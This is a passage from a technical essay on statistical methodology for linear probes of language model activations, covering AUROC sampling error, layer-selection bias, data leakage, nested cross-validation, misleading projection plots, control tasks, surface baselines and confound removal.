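Indirect evidence also suggests that the raw number of coordinates matters little. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models have activations with more coordinates, which should make a direction harder to estimate if all coordinates counted equally. Yet probes on the larger models often needed fewer positive examples. Either the effective dimension grows more slowly than the number of coordinates, or the gap between spam and other emails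 widens with model size.

A low effective dimension doesn't make training accuracy more informative. Cover's theorem depends only on whether the points are linearly independent, and variation in the hundredth decimal place is enough for that. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) notes that the assumption of general position hides the structure of the data, and derives new counts for data that lie exactly on a low-dimensional set. The simplest such set is a flat subspace. If 100 activations lay exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace, a hyperplane could separate only about one in a billion of their labellings, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence against random labels. An experimenter can create this situation by projecting the activations onto 20 directions, chosen without using the labels, before fitting the probe. However, the projection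 may discard the signal.

### Three ways a held-out score misleads

The first difficulty is plain sampling error. If a probe is useless and the test traces are independent, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with standard error

√[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀) ],

where n₁ and n₀ are now the numbers of wrong and correct traces in the test set. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so a useless probe will score between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of experiments. With 10 of each, the standard error is 0.13 and the range is 0.24 to 0.76. The smaller class sets the limit: with 10 wrong traces and 1,000 correct ones, the standard error is still 0.092. To bring it down to 0.02 takes about 420 traces of each class.

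Fitting a probe at every layer and reporting only the best test score makes a chance result more likely to look like signal. With 40 independent layers and no useful probes, the best score would typically be about 2.1 standard errors above chance, or 0.62 with 50 test traces per class and 0.78 with 10. Real layers are strongly correlated because each adds its output to the vector it receives, so the best score is inflated less. If 40 layers behaved like 5 independent ones, the expected best score with 50 traces per class would be 0.57.

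Searches of this kind are common, and some are larger. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and 6 training sets. It then used the AUROC on one dataset to pick the best probe for each training set, and validated those six further. The best score in such a search is biased upwards, so the further tests are needed.

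Reporting only the best layer's score biases the result upward. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether four models answer medical questions correctly, with the questions phrased in four styles. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer averaged 0.557 over the sixteen combinations of model and style and reached 0.622 in one of them. The real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, so layer choice can't explain the result, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for a best-layer score.

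The bias was much smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model and compared the accuracy at the peak layer with the accuracy at a layer chosen on other data. The difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. It could be larger in other experiments, because it depends on the size of the test set and on how much the layers differ.

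The third problem is leakage, which occurs when related examples appear in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a model solves half of the problems in 90% of attempts and the other half in 10%. The experimenter collects 20 traces for each problem and splits the traces at random, so most problems appear in both sets. A probe that only recognises each problem can learn its usual outcome and will be right on 90% of the test traces, but it may do no better than chance on new problems.

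Leakage can also push scores below chance. In a study of exclusive-or features, one experimenter probed a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and some of the probes were right less than half the time. The data were 3,000 true and false statements about cities, and the random split, which put 80% of them in the training set, probably caused the low scores. For example, suppose ten of the statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If five true and three false ones end up in the training set, a probe with no better signal may learn to label statements about India as true. It then gets both test statements wrong, because both are false. If the training set has four of each, the probe learns nothing about India, and its expected accuracy on the other two is 50%. Averaged over all ways of drawing two test statements from the ten, its accuracy is 28%.

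The effect is even stronger when the probe is tested on one example at a time. Suppose there are 50 wrong and 50 correct traces, and the probe predicts that each held-out trace belongs to whichever class is more common among the other 99. It will be wrong every time, because removing a trace leaves its class in the minority. Accuracy well below 50% is therefore more often a sign that the training and test sets are not independent than a sign of a hidden signal that the probe has inverted.

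### A procedure for small samples

The remedies work best together because each deals with a different error. Suppose we have 60 problems with 8 traces each and a model with 40 layers.

1. Split by problem. Divide the 60 problems into five groups of 12 and keep all the traces of a problem in the same group, along with any problems that differ only in names or numbers. Each group serves once as the test set. *Character Information in Language Models* follows the same principle when it divides its data by word, so that no word in a test set occurs in the corresponding training set.

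2. Choose the layer inside the training data. For each test group, divide the other 48 problems into four smaller groups, and compare the 40 layers by how well probes trained on three of them do on the fourth. Refit the probe at the best layer on all 48 problems, then score the test group once. This is nested cross-validation. Every other choice belongs in the inner loop too, including the token position, the strength of the penalty on large weights and the number of directions kept in a projection. Even the means and variances for standardising should come from the training problems alone.

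3. Calculate the AUROC within each test group and average the five values. The five probes may use different layers and put their scores on different scales, so ranking a trace from one group against a trace from another can distort the result.

4. Find the uncertainty by resampling problems. Draw as many problems as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, and include all 8 traces of a problem each time it comes up. Recalculate the AUROC, repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. This cluster bootstrap allows for the fact that attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together.

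5. Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again, including the choice of layer. Repeat this at least 200 times and count how often the shuffled labels do as well as the real ones. If they do so b times in B runs, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

When there are only a few errors, it is hard to hold out examples for choosing the probe's layer and other settings. Tyagi and Heimersheim had no validation set in their main experiments for this reason, and fixed these settings beforehand. This is sound as long as the choice doesn't come from the test data. An experimenter can take the layer from earlier work on the same model, or pick one in the middle of the network before looking at any scores.

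The bootstrap in the fourth step makes a large difference when traces from the same problem resemble one another. If the correlation between the probe's successes on two traces of a problem is 0.5, the problem's 8 traces give about as much information on the probe's accuracy as 1.8 independent traces, and all 480 traces give about as much as 107. A bootstrap that resamples single traces treats all 480 as independent, so its interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

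With very few groups, the cluster bootstrap breaks down. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, trained probes to recognise unsafe responses and chose the layer on a separate validation set. In one validation set, all the positive examples came from a single family of related scenarios. As a result, 3,491 of the 10,000 bootstrap samples contained only one class, so their balanced accuracy was undefined. This is about the rate expected with ten families, since the chance of missing a given one in ten draws is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The remaining samples give an interval, but it doesn't measure how the probe would do on a second family of unsafe responses, which would require data from more families.

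The bootstrap also holds the fitted probes fixed, so the interval reflects how their score would vary with other test problems, but not how the probes themselves would vary with other training problems. When examples are few, the second kind of variation can be larger. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated their Gemma and Llama experiments with ten different shuffles of the data, which reveals some of this variation.

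Rerunning the whole pipeline on shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, corrects for the search over layers. Suppose the best of 40 layers has an AUROC of 0.62 with 50 test traces per class. For a single probe chosen in advance, this would be two standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.02. But if the layers were independent, the best of 40 would reach 0.62 on shuffled labels about half the time, so the p-value would be about 0.5. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used nested cross-validation and label shuffling to test probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The study had 100 examples and 8,192 coordinates, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly even without a signal. Nested cross-validation gave an accuracy of 0.87 for predicting how the model would respond to a prompt, which was compared with results from 200 shuffles at each layer.

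The procedure takes a modest amount of compute. For the 60 problems, one run takes 805 fits, and 200 shuffles take about 161,000. Each fit is a small regression on activations already stored, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

The shuffling also has to preserve the grouping of traces by problem. If labels are shuffled across all 480 traces, every problem gets a similar mix of right and wrong attempts. In the real data, some problems are nearly always solved and others nearly never, so the shuffled scores vary too little and the p-value is too small. When every problem has the same number of traces, the simplest fix is to swap whole sets of eight labels between problems.

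A small p-value shows that the labels are related to something in the activations of new problems from the same source, but it doesn't identify what that is. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to correctness, but also any link to the length, wording or difficulty of a question, so a probe that relied entirely on difficulty would also fall to chance. The medical study's shuffled labels therefore can't support its conclusion that the probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states".

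## Reading plots and low-dimensional projections

Plotting activations on a page means reducing thousands of coordinates to two, so every plot depends on a choice of projection. Papers on probes often show a scatter plot in which right and wrong traces form two separate clouds. Such a plot may be strong evidence or none at all, depending on whether the experimenter used the labels to choose the projection and whether the plot shows the same traces used to choose it.

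### What each projection optimises

| Projection | Uses labels? | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | no | variance of the projected points |
| t-SNE | no | agreement between close neighbours in the full space and on the page |
| UMAP | no | the same, with more weight on the overall layout |
| Difference of means | yes | distance between the projected class means |
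| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | yes | variance between classes divided by variance within them |
| Logistic regression probe | yes | fit to the labels, less a penalty on large weights |

PCA first finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows the first two of these components. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear, so a point's position in the plot is not a weighted sum of its activation coordinates. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, point out that t-SNE does not preserve global distances. The gap between two t-SNE clusters therefore does not measure how far apart their activations are.

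### Two clouds made of noise

Suppose the activations contain nothing but noise. We draw 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, with every coordinate an independent standard normal number, and label 50 of them "right" and 50 "wrong" at random. The difference between the two class means is then nothing but sampling noise, and with n = 50 points per class its length is about

√(2d/n) = √(2 × 4,096 / 50) = 12.8.

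If we project the points onto this direction, the projected class means are 12.8 apart, which is the length of the difference between the original means. The standard deviation within each class is about 1, because a point's deviation from its class mean is independent of the direction. The plot therefore shows two clouds about 12.8 standard deviations apart. The direction is arbitrary for new points, so the expected gap between their class means is zero. With 50 new points per class, the measured gap will usually lie between −0.4 and 0.4.

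A real signal changes this picture surprisingly little. Let D again be the true distance between the class centres, in standard deviations:

| True gap D | Gap in a plot of the training traces | Gap in a plot of new traces | Accuracy on new traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 6 | 14.1 | 2.5 | 90% |

No reader could tell the three training plots apart by eye. Comparing the gaps numerically works better, because the gap for random labels varies by only about 0.14 between shuffles. This comparison can distinguish the gap of 14.1 from random labels, but it would usually miss the gap of 13.0.

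Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, turned this comparison into a formal test. They drew two samples of 50 points from the same Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, fitted a linear classifier to tell them apart, and plotted the points along the classifier's direction. The samples looked very well separated. They then shuffled the labels, refitted the classifier and replotted the points, and the shuffled classes looked just as well separated. The original gap was unremarkable compared with the gaps from 100 shuffles. Refitting is essential because relabelling the points along the old direction would mix the classes and make the original separation look impressive by comparison. *diproperm* (2020), a free R package, runs the test and draws the diagnostic plots.

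The result can depend on how one measures the gap between the projected class means. In a second example, Wei and colleagues compared a Gaussian sample with one from a distribution with the same mean but heavier tails. The plain distance between the projected means was about the same for real and shuffled labels, but the distance divided by the spread within the classes was much larger for the real labels. This happens because each training point pulls its own class mean towards itself, and points far from the overall mean pull harder. Shuffling puts near and far points in the same class, which widens the spread. If wrong traces merely vary more than right ones, an experimenter could mistake the larger scaled distance for a difference in means. Wei and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data with equal class sizes, the test on the plain distance remains valid even if the classes vary by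 different amounts.

Biologists had the same problem with partial least-squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which looks for the direction with the greatest covariance between the projected data and the labels. With two classes, its first component lies along the difference between the class means. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) randomly labelled random points and raised the number of features from half to 200 times the number of points. The two classes moved steadily apart, and PLS-DA separated them perfectly once there were at least twice as many features as points. The cross-validated error stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 throughout. The formula above accounts for the trend. With N points in two equal classes, it becomes 2√(d/N), which rises from 1.4 standard deviations at the lowest ratio of features to points to 28 at the highest.

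### Data piling

A projection chosen using the labels can look even more striking. *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* (Ahn and Marron, 2010) studies directions along which all points of one class project to a single value and all points of the other class to another. For points in general position, such directions exist whenever the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one, and there are usually infinitely many. The maximal data piling direction is the one with the greatest distance between the two values.

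Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, shows that the maximal direction is at right angles to all the variation within each class. In the noise data, the 50 points of each class vary in 49 directions, so the maximal direction must avoid 98 of the 4,096 dimensions. The part of the mean difference in the other 3,998 has length √(2 × 3,998 / 50) = 12.6. The gap between the classes is therefore almost as wide as before, but the spread within each class is now zero. The plot that uses the difference of means shows two round clouds, while the plot that uses the maximal direction, only about 9 degrees away, shows two spikes.

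LDA maximizes the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them. In high dimensions, it can produce piling by making the variance within classes zero. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, therefore treat LDA as well defined only when there are fewer dimensions than points minus one. Software that returns an LDA direction for 100 raw activations must have done something extra, such as adding a penalty or reducing the dimension first, and the plot depends on which method it used.

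Carmichael and Marron also show that a classifier's tuning affects how the projected data look. They study the support vector machine, a linear classifier designed to leave the widest empty margin between the classes. With a small tuning constant C and equal class sizes, its direction is exactly the difference of means. With a large C in high dimensions, it behaves like a modified version of the maximal piling direction, and all the points on the margin project to the same value. Logistic regression behaves similarly. A strong penalty brings its direction close to the difference of means, while a vanishing penalty on separable data leads to the widest margin. How tightly the training traces bunch together along a probe's direction can therefore reflect the penalty rather than how the model represents errors.

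A direction that shows piling may still be useful. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies benign overfitting, in which a classifier fits its training data perfectly but also does well on new data.

### Reducing the dimension before looking

A PCA plot avoids most of this because PCA chooses its directions without the labels. If we reduce the noise to k = 2 components and whiten them (rescale each to variance 1), the class means differ by about √(2k/n) = √(4/50) ≈ 0.28, which is too small to notice in a plot.

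Keeping more components brings the artificial gap back. If we keep 20 and then project onto the difference of the class means, the gap is 0.9. If we keep all 99 components that 100 points allow, the gap is 2.0 and the spread within each class is again zero. Applying PCA first is therefore reassuring only when the number of components kept is small compared with the number of traces.

The protection also disappears if the experimenter looks at many plots and publishes the best one, because the choice of plot then depends on the labels even though PCA doesn't use them. The first ten components give 45 pairs. In pure noise, the best pair typically has a gap of about 0.46. If the experimenter also searches 40 layers, and the layers are independent, the best of the 1,800 plots has a gap of about 0.75. A line halfway between the class means would then sort about 65% of the plotted points correctly,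 although the labels are random. Real layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, but a person looking at plots will also notice an isolated clump or a curved boundary, so the search covers more patterns than a gap between means.

### What PCA can hide

PCA can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a property that is decodable but contributes little variance. A gap of D between two equally large classes adds D²/4 to the variance along its direction. If the variance within the classes is 1 along that direction and 30 along some irrelevant one, D has to exceed 10.8 before the class difference becomes the first component. At D = 2, a probe with the true direction would be right 84% of the time, yet the difference could be missing from the plot.

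Even without a dominant irrelevant direction, PCA needs a lot of data. Ahn explains that when a sample is small and the true variances are fairly close to equal, the sample components behave as if the variances were exactly equal, so their directions are arbitrary. In the standard large-sample theory, with N points in d dimensions and noise of variance 1 in every direction, the first component carries information about a direction only if the variance there exceeds about 1 + √(d/N). For 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, this threshold is 7.4, so D must be greater than about 5.

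*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) shows how an irrelevant property can dominate a plot. Lee gave 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, to Gemma 3 4B and recorded the activation just before the model's answer. At layer 12, the first principal component accounted for 92.2% of the variance. Its correlation with the length of the activation vector was 0.99995, so the horizontal axis of the PCA plot showed almost only length. When Lee rescaled every vector to length 1, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

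In Lee's PCA plots, the four kinds of statement did not form clean clusters at any of the four depths plotted. But a linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, on families of statements absent from its training data. The probe may have relied on something other than coherence, because every coherent statement was a control written to accompany the others. In either case, the PCA plots did not clearly show the difference that the probe used.

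In reasoning models, the leading components may reflect how far the reasoning has progressed. Duraipandian and colleagues studied small models trained with two methods, CODI and COCONUT, to reason in six successive hidden vectors instead of written steps. Their PCA plots of 8,792 grade-school problems separate early steps from late ones, but for COCONUT the average paths of correct and incorrect attempts nearly coincide. They write that PCA cannot separate correct from incorrect COCONUT attempts. That is true of the two plotted components, but a probe might still find a difference in the remaining dimensions.

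They also draw conclusions about the model's strategy from plots. With COCONUT, the cloud of points widens over the six steps, which they interpret as the model keeping several lines of reasoning open. But each point is one problem at one step, so a wider cloud means that the vectors for different problems have moved apart. It doesn't show how many solutions the model is considering for any one problem.

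### When a cluster plot supports a probe

Some papers present a plot made without labels as confirmation of a probe's result. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false answers and drew a t-SNE plot at the layer with the best-performing probe. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B's activations formed two clusters with a thin margin between them. Aiersilan concludes that the separation is "genuine" and not an artifact of the linear classifier.

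This argument has some merit, since t-SNE doesn't use labels and can't produce the 12.8-standard-deviation gap. But the labels did determine which layer to plot. The colours also show only that the clusters line up with the labels, and a difference in dataset format can produce equally clean clusters. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.915 on held-out answers is better evidence than the plot, and it implies that the classes overlap.

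Aiersilan also reports a "classifier-free" measure, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. It still uses the labels, so it isn't zero even when they are random. If the spread is the typical distance of a point from its class mean, random labels give a ratio of about √(2/n) for n answers per class, or 0.10 when n is 200. This baseline is the same at every layer, so the rise in the ratio through the early layers is more informative than its value at any one layer.

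Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used projections more carefully. They divided correct reasoning traces from three models into short spans and had GPT-5 label each span with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They then reduced the activations to 128 principal components, applied LDA, and computed one direction per operation. They fitted every stage on training questions, scored spans from other questions, and repeated the procedure with random labels. They plotted held-out spans and described the plots as illustrations of the scores.

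They then repeated the analysis without LDA, using only PCA fitted on the training data. With 8 components, the AUROC averaged over the operations ranged from 0.846 to 0.908 across the three models. With 128 components it ranged from 0.872 to 0.938, and most of the gain had appeared by 32. Held-out scores had already ruled out overfitting by LDA as the source of the separation. The PCA results also show that the operations differ along high-variance directions, so the separation doesn't depend on a supervised search through low-variance ones.

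These directions distinguish steps by kind, not by correctness. When Jeong and colleagues applied the LDA probes to traces with wrong final answers, the AUROC for recognising the operation was 0.955 on spans with factual errors and 0.971 on comparable spans without them. A plot along these axes could therefore separate the operations clearly while mixing correct and incorrect steps.

### A plot that can count as evidence

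The safest approach is to fit the projection on one set of problems, plot the traces from another set, and show a random-label version beside it. With 60 problems and 8 traces each, an experimenter might fit on 48 problems and plot the 96 traces from the other 12. Every choice behind the plot should be made using only the fitting problems, as with a held-out score. If the classes still separate, it can't be because the projection was fitted to the plotted traces.

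For the random-label version, the experimenter shuffles the labels between problems as in the small-sample procedure, refits everything and draws the result on the same scale. One such plot shows readers roughly what chance looks like. Nineteen mixed with the real plot give a rough test, because a colleague who hasn't seen the data has a 5% chance of picking out the real one by luck.

For PCA, the experimenter should fix the layer and the pair of components before colouring the points. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new points on an existing map, so the experimenter can instead choose the layer and settings on the fitting problems, then compute a new map of the held-out traces alone. In each case, the caption should identify the traces that determined the projection and give the number of plots the experimenter looked at and the held-out AUROC.

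## Ruling out format, length and wording

If a probe scores well on new problems, something in the activations varies with correctness, but the same thing may be visible in the text. Wrong traces may be longer than right ones, break off at the token limit or contain more second thoughts, and activations reflect all of this. Experimenters have two kinds of control. They can train the probe on random labels to measure how much it can learn by itself, and they can measure how well a classifier does from the text alone, which is called a surface baseline.

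### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reads grammar from a model's activations or learns it during its own training. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word based on the surrounding text.

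For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and applied it to every occurrence of that word. If "run" drew the adverb tag, the correct answer for "run" was "adverb" in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activation and memorise the tag. It can do this only for words that occur in the training data, which limits how high control accuracy can go. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

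selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar than the linear probe's score, because the larger probe could have memorised each word's usual tag. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

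A control task for reasoning errors must assign random labels to something that recurs across problems, as words recur across sentences. Labelling final answers would work better than labelling problems. If the experimenter splits the data by problem, no test problem occurs in training, so every probe scores at chance on random problem labels. If each final answer has a random label instead, so that "12" is always "wrong" and "15" always "right", control accuracy on new problems shows how easily the probe can recognise an answer and memorise its label.

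Accuracy on a control task can depend on the model's weights as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn such a task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and again with random ones. With random weights, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a logistic regression probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural-network probe. It fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for a third method, which tunes a prefix of artificial input vectors until GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

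Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the activations, so a difference in selectivity between two models doesn't show which one represents the property better.

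### Why random labels can't detect a confound

A control task trains the probe on random labels to measure its capacity to memorise. It can't detect a confound that is present in the activations, because the random labels are unrelated to both the confound and correctness.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong traces, and 80% of the wrong ones but only 20% of the right ones exceed 600 tokens. A probe that uses only this length threshold classifies 80% of the traces correctly. It scores 50% on random labels, so its selectivity is 30 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. A stronger confound would raise selectivity further, so high selectivity does not rule out a confound. The permutation test for small samples has the same limitation, and both tests need to be paired with one that uses the confound directly.

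### Building a surface baseline

A surface baseline, used as a comparison for the probe, is a classifier that predicts correctness from the text alone. If it matches the probe, the experimenter has no evidence that the activations add anything. If the probe does better, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the baseline was.

In principle, a good enough text classifier can match any probe. A model computes each activation from its fixed weights and the tokens up to that point, so anyone with the text and enough computing power could reproduce it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the plain version but is less useful to a reader without the key. They therefore measure information relative to a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Similarly,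 activations can only add information relative to what a particular family of classifiers extracts from the text, and a claim that they do is easier to support when that family is weaker.

Logistic regression on word counts is a weak baseline. It gives "30 + 62 = 92" and "30 + 92 = 62" the same score because they contain the same tokens, although only the first is correct. A probe could tell the equations apart, but any reader who can add could too, so outperforming word counts proves little about the probe. Word counts are still worth trying because they take little compute and sometimes outperform the probe, as they did for looped language models, which is informative given how weak they are.

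A strong baseline combines several kinds of feature:

| Features | What they capture in a trace |
|---|---|
| Numbers of tokens, steps, equations and digits | long, rambling or unusually short attempts |
| Format: final answer present, token limit reached | attempts that broke off |
| Word sequences and short character sequences | "wait", "let me check", unusual symbols |
| Average of the token embeddings, before any layer | vocabulary and topic |
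| Probability of the text under a different language model | steps that are surprising to another model |
| Score from a small language model fine-tuned on the text | word order and some of the mathematics |

The comparison is fair only if the baseline has the same text as the probe. If the probe reads the end of the first step, the baseline should get the problem and that step, and nothing later. It should also get the same training problems and as much tuning as the probe. Simple counts often need a nonlinear classifier, such as a set of decision trees, because very short and very long traces may both be signs of an error. A few well-chosen counts can work well. The eleven text features of Subhnil and colleagues nearly matched their much larger confidence probe.

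### Testing what the probe adds

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can mislead, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues explain. Suppose an activation contains only the grammatical information that a word's identity leaves open, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this activation would do worse than a baseline that uses only the word's identity. The difference would be negative even though the activation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

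Their alternative, conditional probing, trains one classifier on the baseline features and another on the baseline features plus the activation, then takes the difference:

gain = performance(baseline + activation) − performance(baseline).

Conditional probing of the transformer RoBERTa showed that part-of-speech information persists into the later layers, except for what was already available from the words themselves, which decays. Subtracting a baseline probe's score had suggested that part-of-speech information in general decays in those layers.

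The size of the gain depends on how far the two scores overlap. Suppose a surface baseline has an AUROC of 0.78 and a probe 0.75, and that both scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in right and wrong traces. Subtraction gives −0.03 however the scores are related. The best combination of the two does better the less they are correlated among traces of the same class:

| Correlation between the scores within a class | AUROC of the combination | Gain over the baseline |
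|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.87 | 0.78 | 0 |

With few examples, adding thousands of raw coordinates to a handful of text features can make the combined classifier worse through noise alone. Adding the probe's score as a single extra feature is safer. The experimenter divides the training problems into groups and scores each group with a probe fitted on the others. The experimenter then trains the combined classifier on these scores and the text features, and a baseline on the text features alone. Finally, the experimenter refits the probe on all the training problems, uses it to score the test problems, and evaluates both classifiers on them.

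The probe scores used to train the combined classifier have to come from probes fitted on other problems. Otherwise the scores would be misleadingly perfect, and the classifier would rely on them and make no use of the text. The cluster bootstrap interval for the gain should be computed on the difference between the two AUROCs, since both classifiers do poorly on some of the same problems.

### Stating the controls in advance

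A researcher who builds the baseline after seeing the probe's score can stop improving the baseline as soon as the probe scores higher. Braun (2026) avoids this in *Excess Separability* by declaring the baseline first. Braun tests whether activations show that a model was trained on test questions. He uses a probe to distinguish questions the model may have been trained on from questions it wasn't, but the two sets may also differ in topic or style.

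Braun calls the features that could explain such a difference the nuisance family: averaged token embeddings, character sequences, counts of length and format, and probabilities under a separate language model. The protocol requires reporting the accuracy of a classifier trained on these features before any probe results. If this classifier can tell the sets apart, the protocol allows no conclusion from the probe, however well the probe performs.

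This rule decided two of the six audits in the first round. WikiMIA, a popular test set, consists of Wikipedia text from before and after a cutoff date. The nuisance classifier separated the two halves with 86% accuracy, so a probe's success there can't show that the model remembers the earlier half. On the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, the nuisance classifier scored 49% to 52%. A positive probe result on that split would have been evidence that the model remembers its training text, but Braun found no positive result.

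Braun also found that a larger set of control features can be a weaker control. In simulations with no contamination, a baseline classifier trained on 96 control features was 65% accurate, while one trained on 1,200 was only 57% accurate, because more features need more examples to fit. This increased the probe's advantage over the baseline, and a test based on that advantage gave false positives in 3% of runs with the small set and 99% with the large one. Experimenters should report the baseline's accuracy for each group of features as well as the whole set, and check that adding a group doesn't lower it.

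Braun's final test instead compares layers with one another, so the baseline's accuracy cancels out. It also subtracts a correction for how easily a probe can tell apart two sets the model has never seen, measured at each layer. On a model whose training data included known test questions, one of four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the correction was an estimate, and it varied more than the random scores used to judge significance. Once Braun accounted for this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

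Researchers who probe for reasoning errors could follow these steps in the same order. They would first publish the list of text features and the baseline's accuracy, then the gain from adding the probe. As Braun notes, the list is always finite, so a gain shows only that the probe improves on the listed features. Publishing the list lets critics add other features and repeat the comparison.

### A confound that matches the label exactly

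Some researchers try to remove a confound from the activations instead of comparing the probe with a baseline. In this method, called residualising, they fit a regression that predicts each activation from the confound, subtract the prediction, and probe the remainder. The method fails when the confound and the label coincide.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used it to test whether Qwen3-14B represents different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets. LogiQA 2.0, which contains logic questions, stood for deduction, and ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions, stood for induction. αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, stood for abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt,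 before the model had written anything.

At layer 32 of 40, a logistic regression probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave a p-value below 0.0002. Sahoo and colleagues then made four checks:

1. A probe for the dataset also scored 100%, as it had to, since the dataset determines the label.
2. A classifier with only the number of answer options, which is two in αNLI and four in the other datasets, scored 33.3%.
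3. A probe restricted to the two datasets with four options remained near-perfect.
4. After a regression removed the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response from the activations, the probe fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, and the closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5% of cases. When they pushed activations from one kind towards another on a small set of questions the model had got wrong, 40.0% of the answers became correct, compared with 31.7% after random pushes of equal size. The difference was not significant (p = 0.286).

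The paper concludes that the separation is "entirely driven by format confounds". Its main evidence is the drop to chance in the fourth check, but that drop would have occurred whatever the activations contained.

The reason is that the regression included the dataset. Ordinary least squares with an indicator for each dataset leaves residuals rᵢ that average zero within every dataset:

Σ rᵢ = 0, summed over the questions i of any one dataset.

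Each dataset here is also a class, so all three classes have the same mean residual. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that a linear classifier then can't achieve a lower expected log loss than one that ignores its input. This follows because log loss is convex, so a classifier's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. A linear classifier's average score is its score on the mean residual, which is the same for every class. The lowest expected loss therefore comes from predicting the base rates, which gives an accuracy of one third with three equal classes.

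Sahoo and colleagues would have reported the same drop to chance even if the model had computed which kind of reasoning each question required and encoded it in one activation coordinate as exactly 1 for deductive questions and 0 for all others. The regression would predict this coordinate perfectly from the dataset, so its residual would be 0 everywhere.

They used ridge regression, whose penalty leaves a small part of each difference in place. With a penalty of 1 and 250 questions per class, about 0.4% remains, which hardly changes the argument. They acknowledge that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only the number of options and response length to future work. That experiment would help test their claim, because neither variable determines the label.

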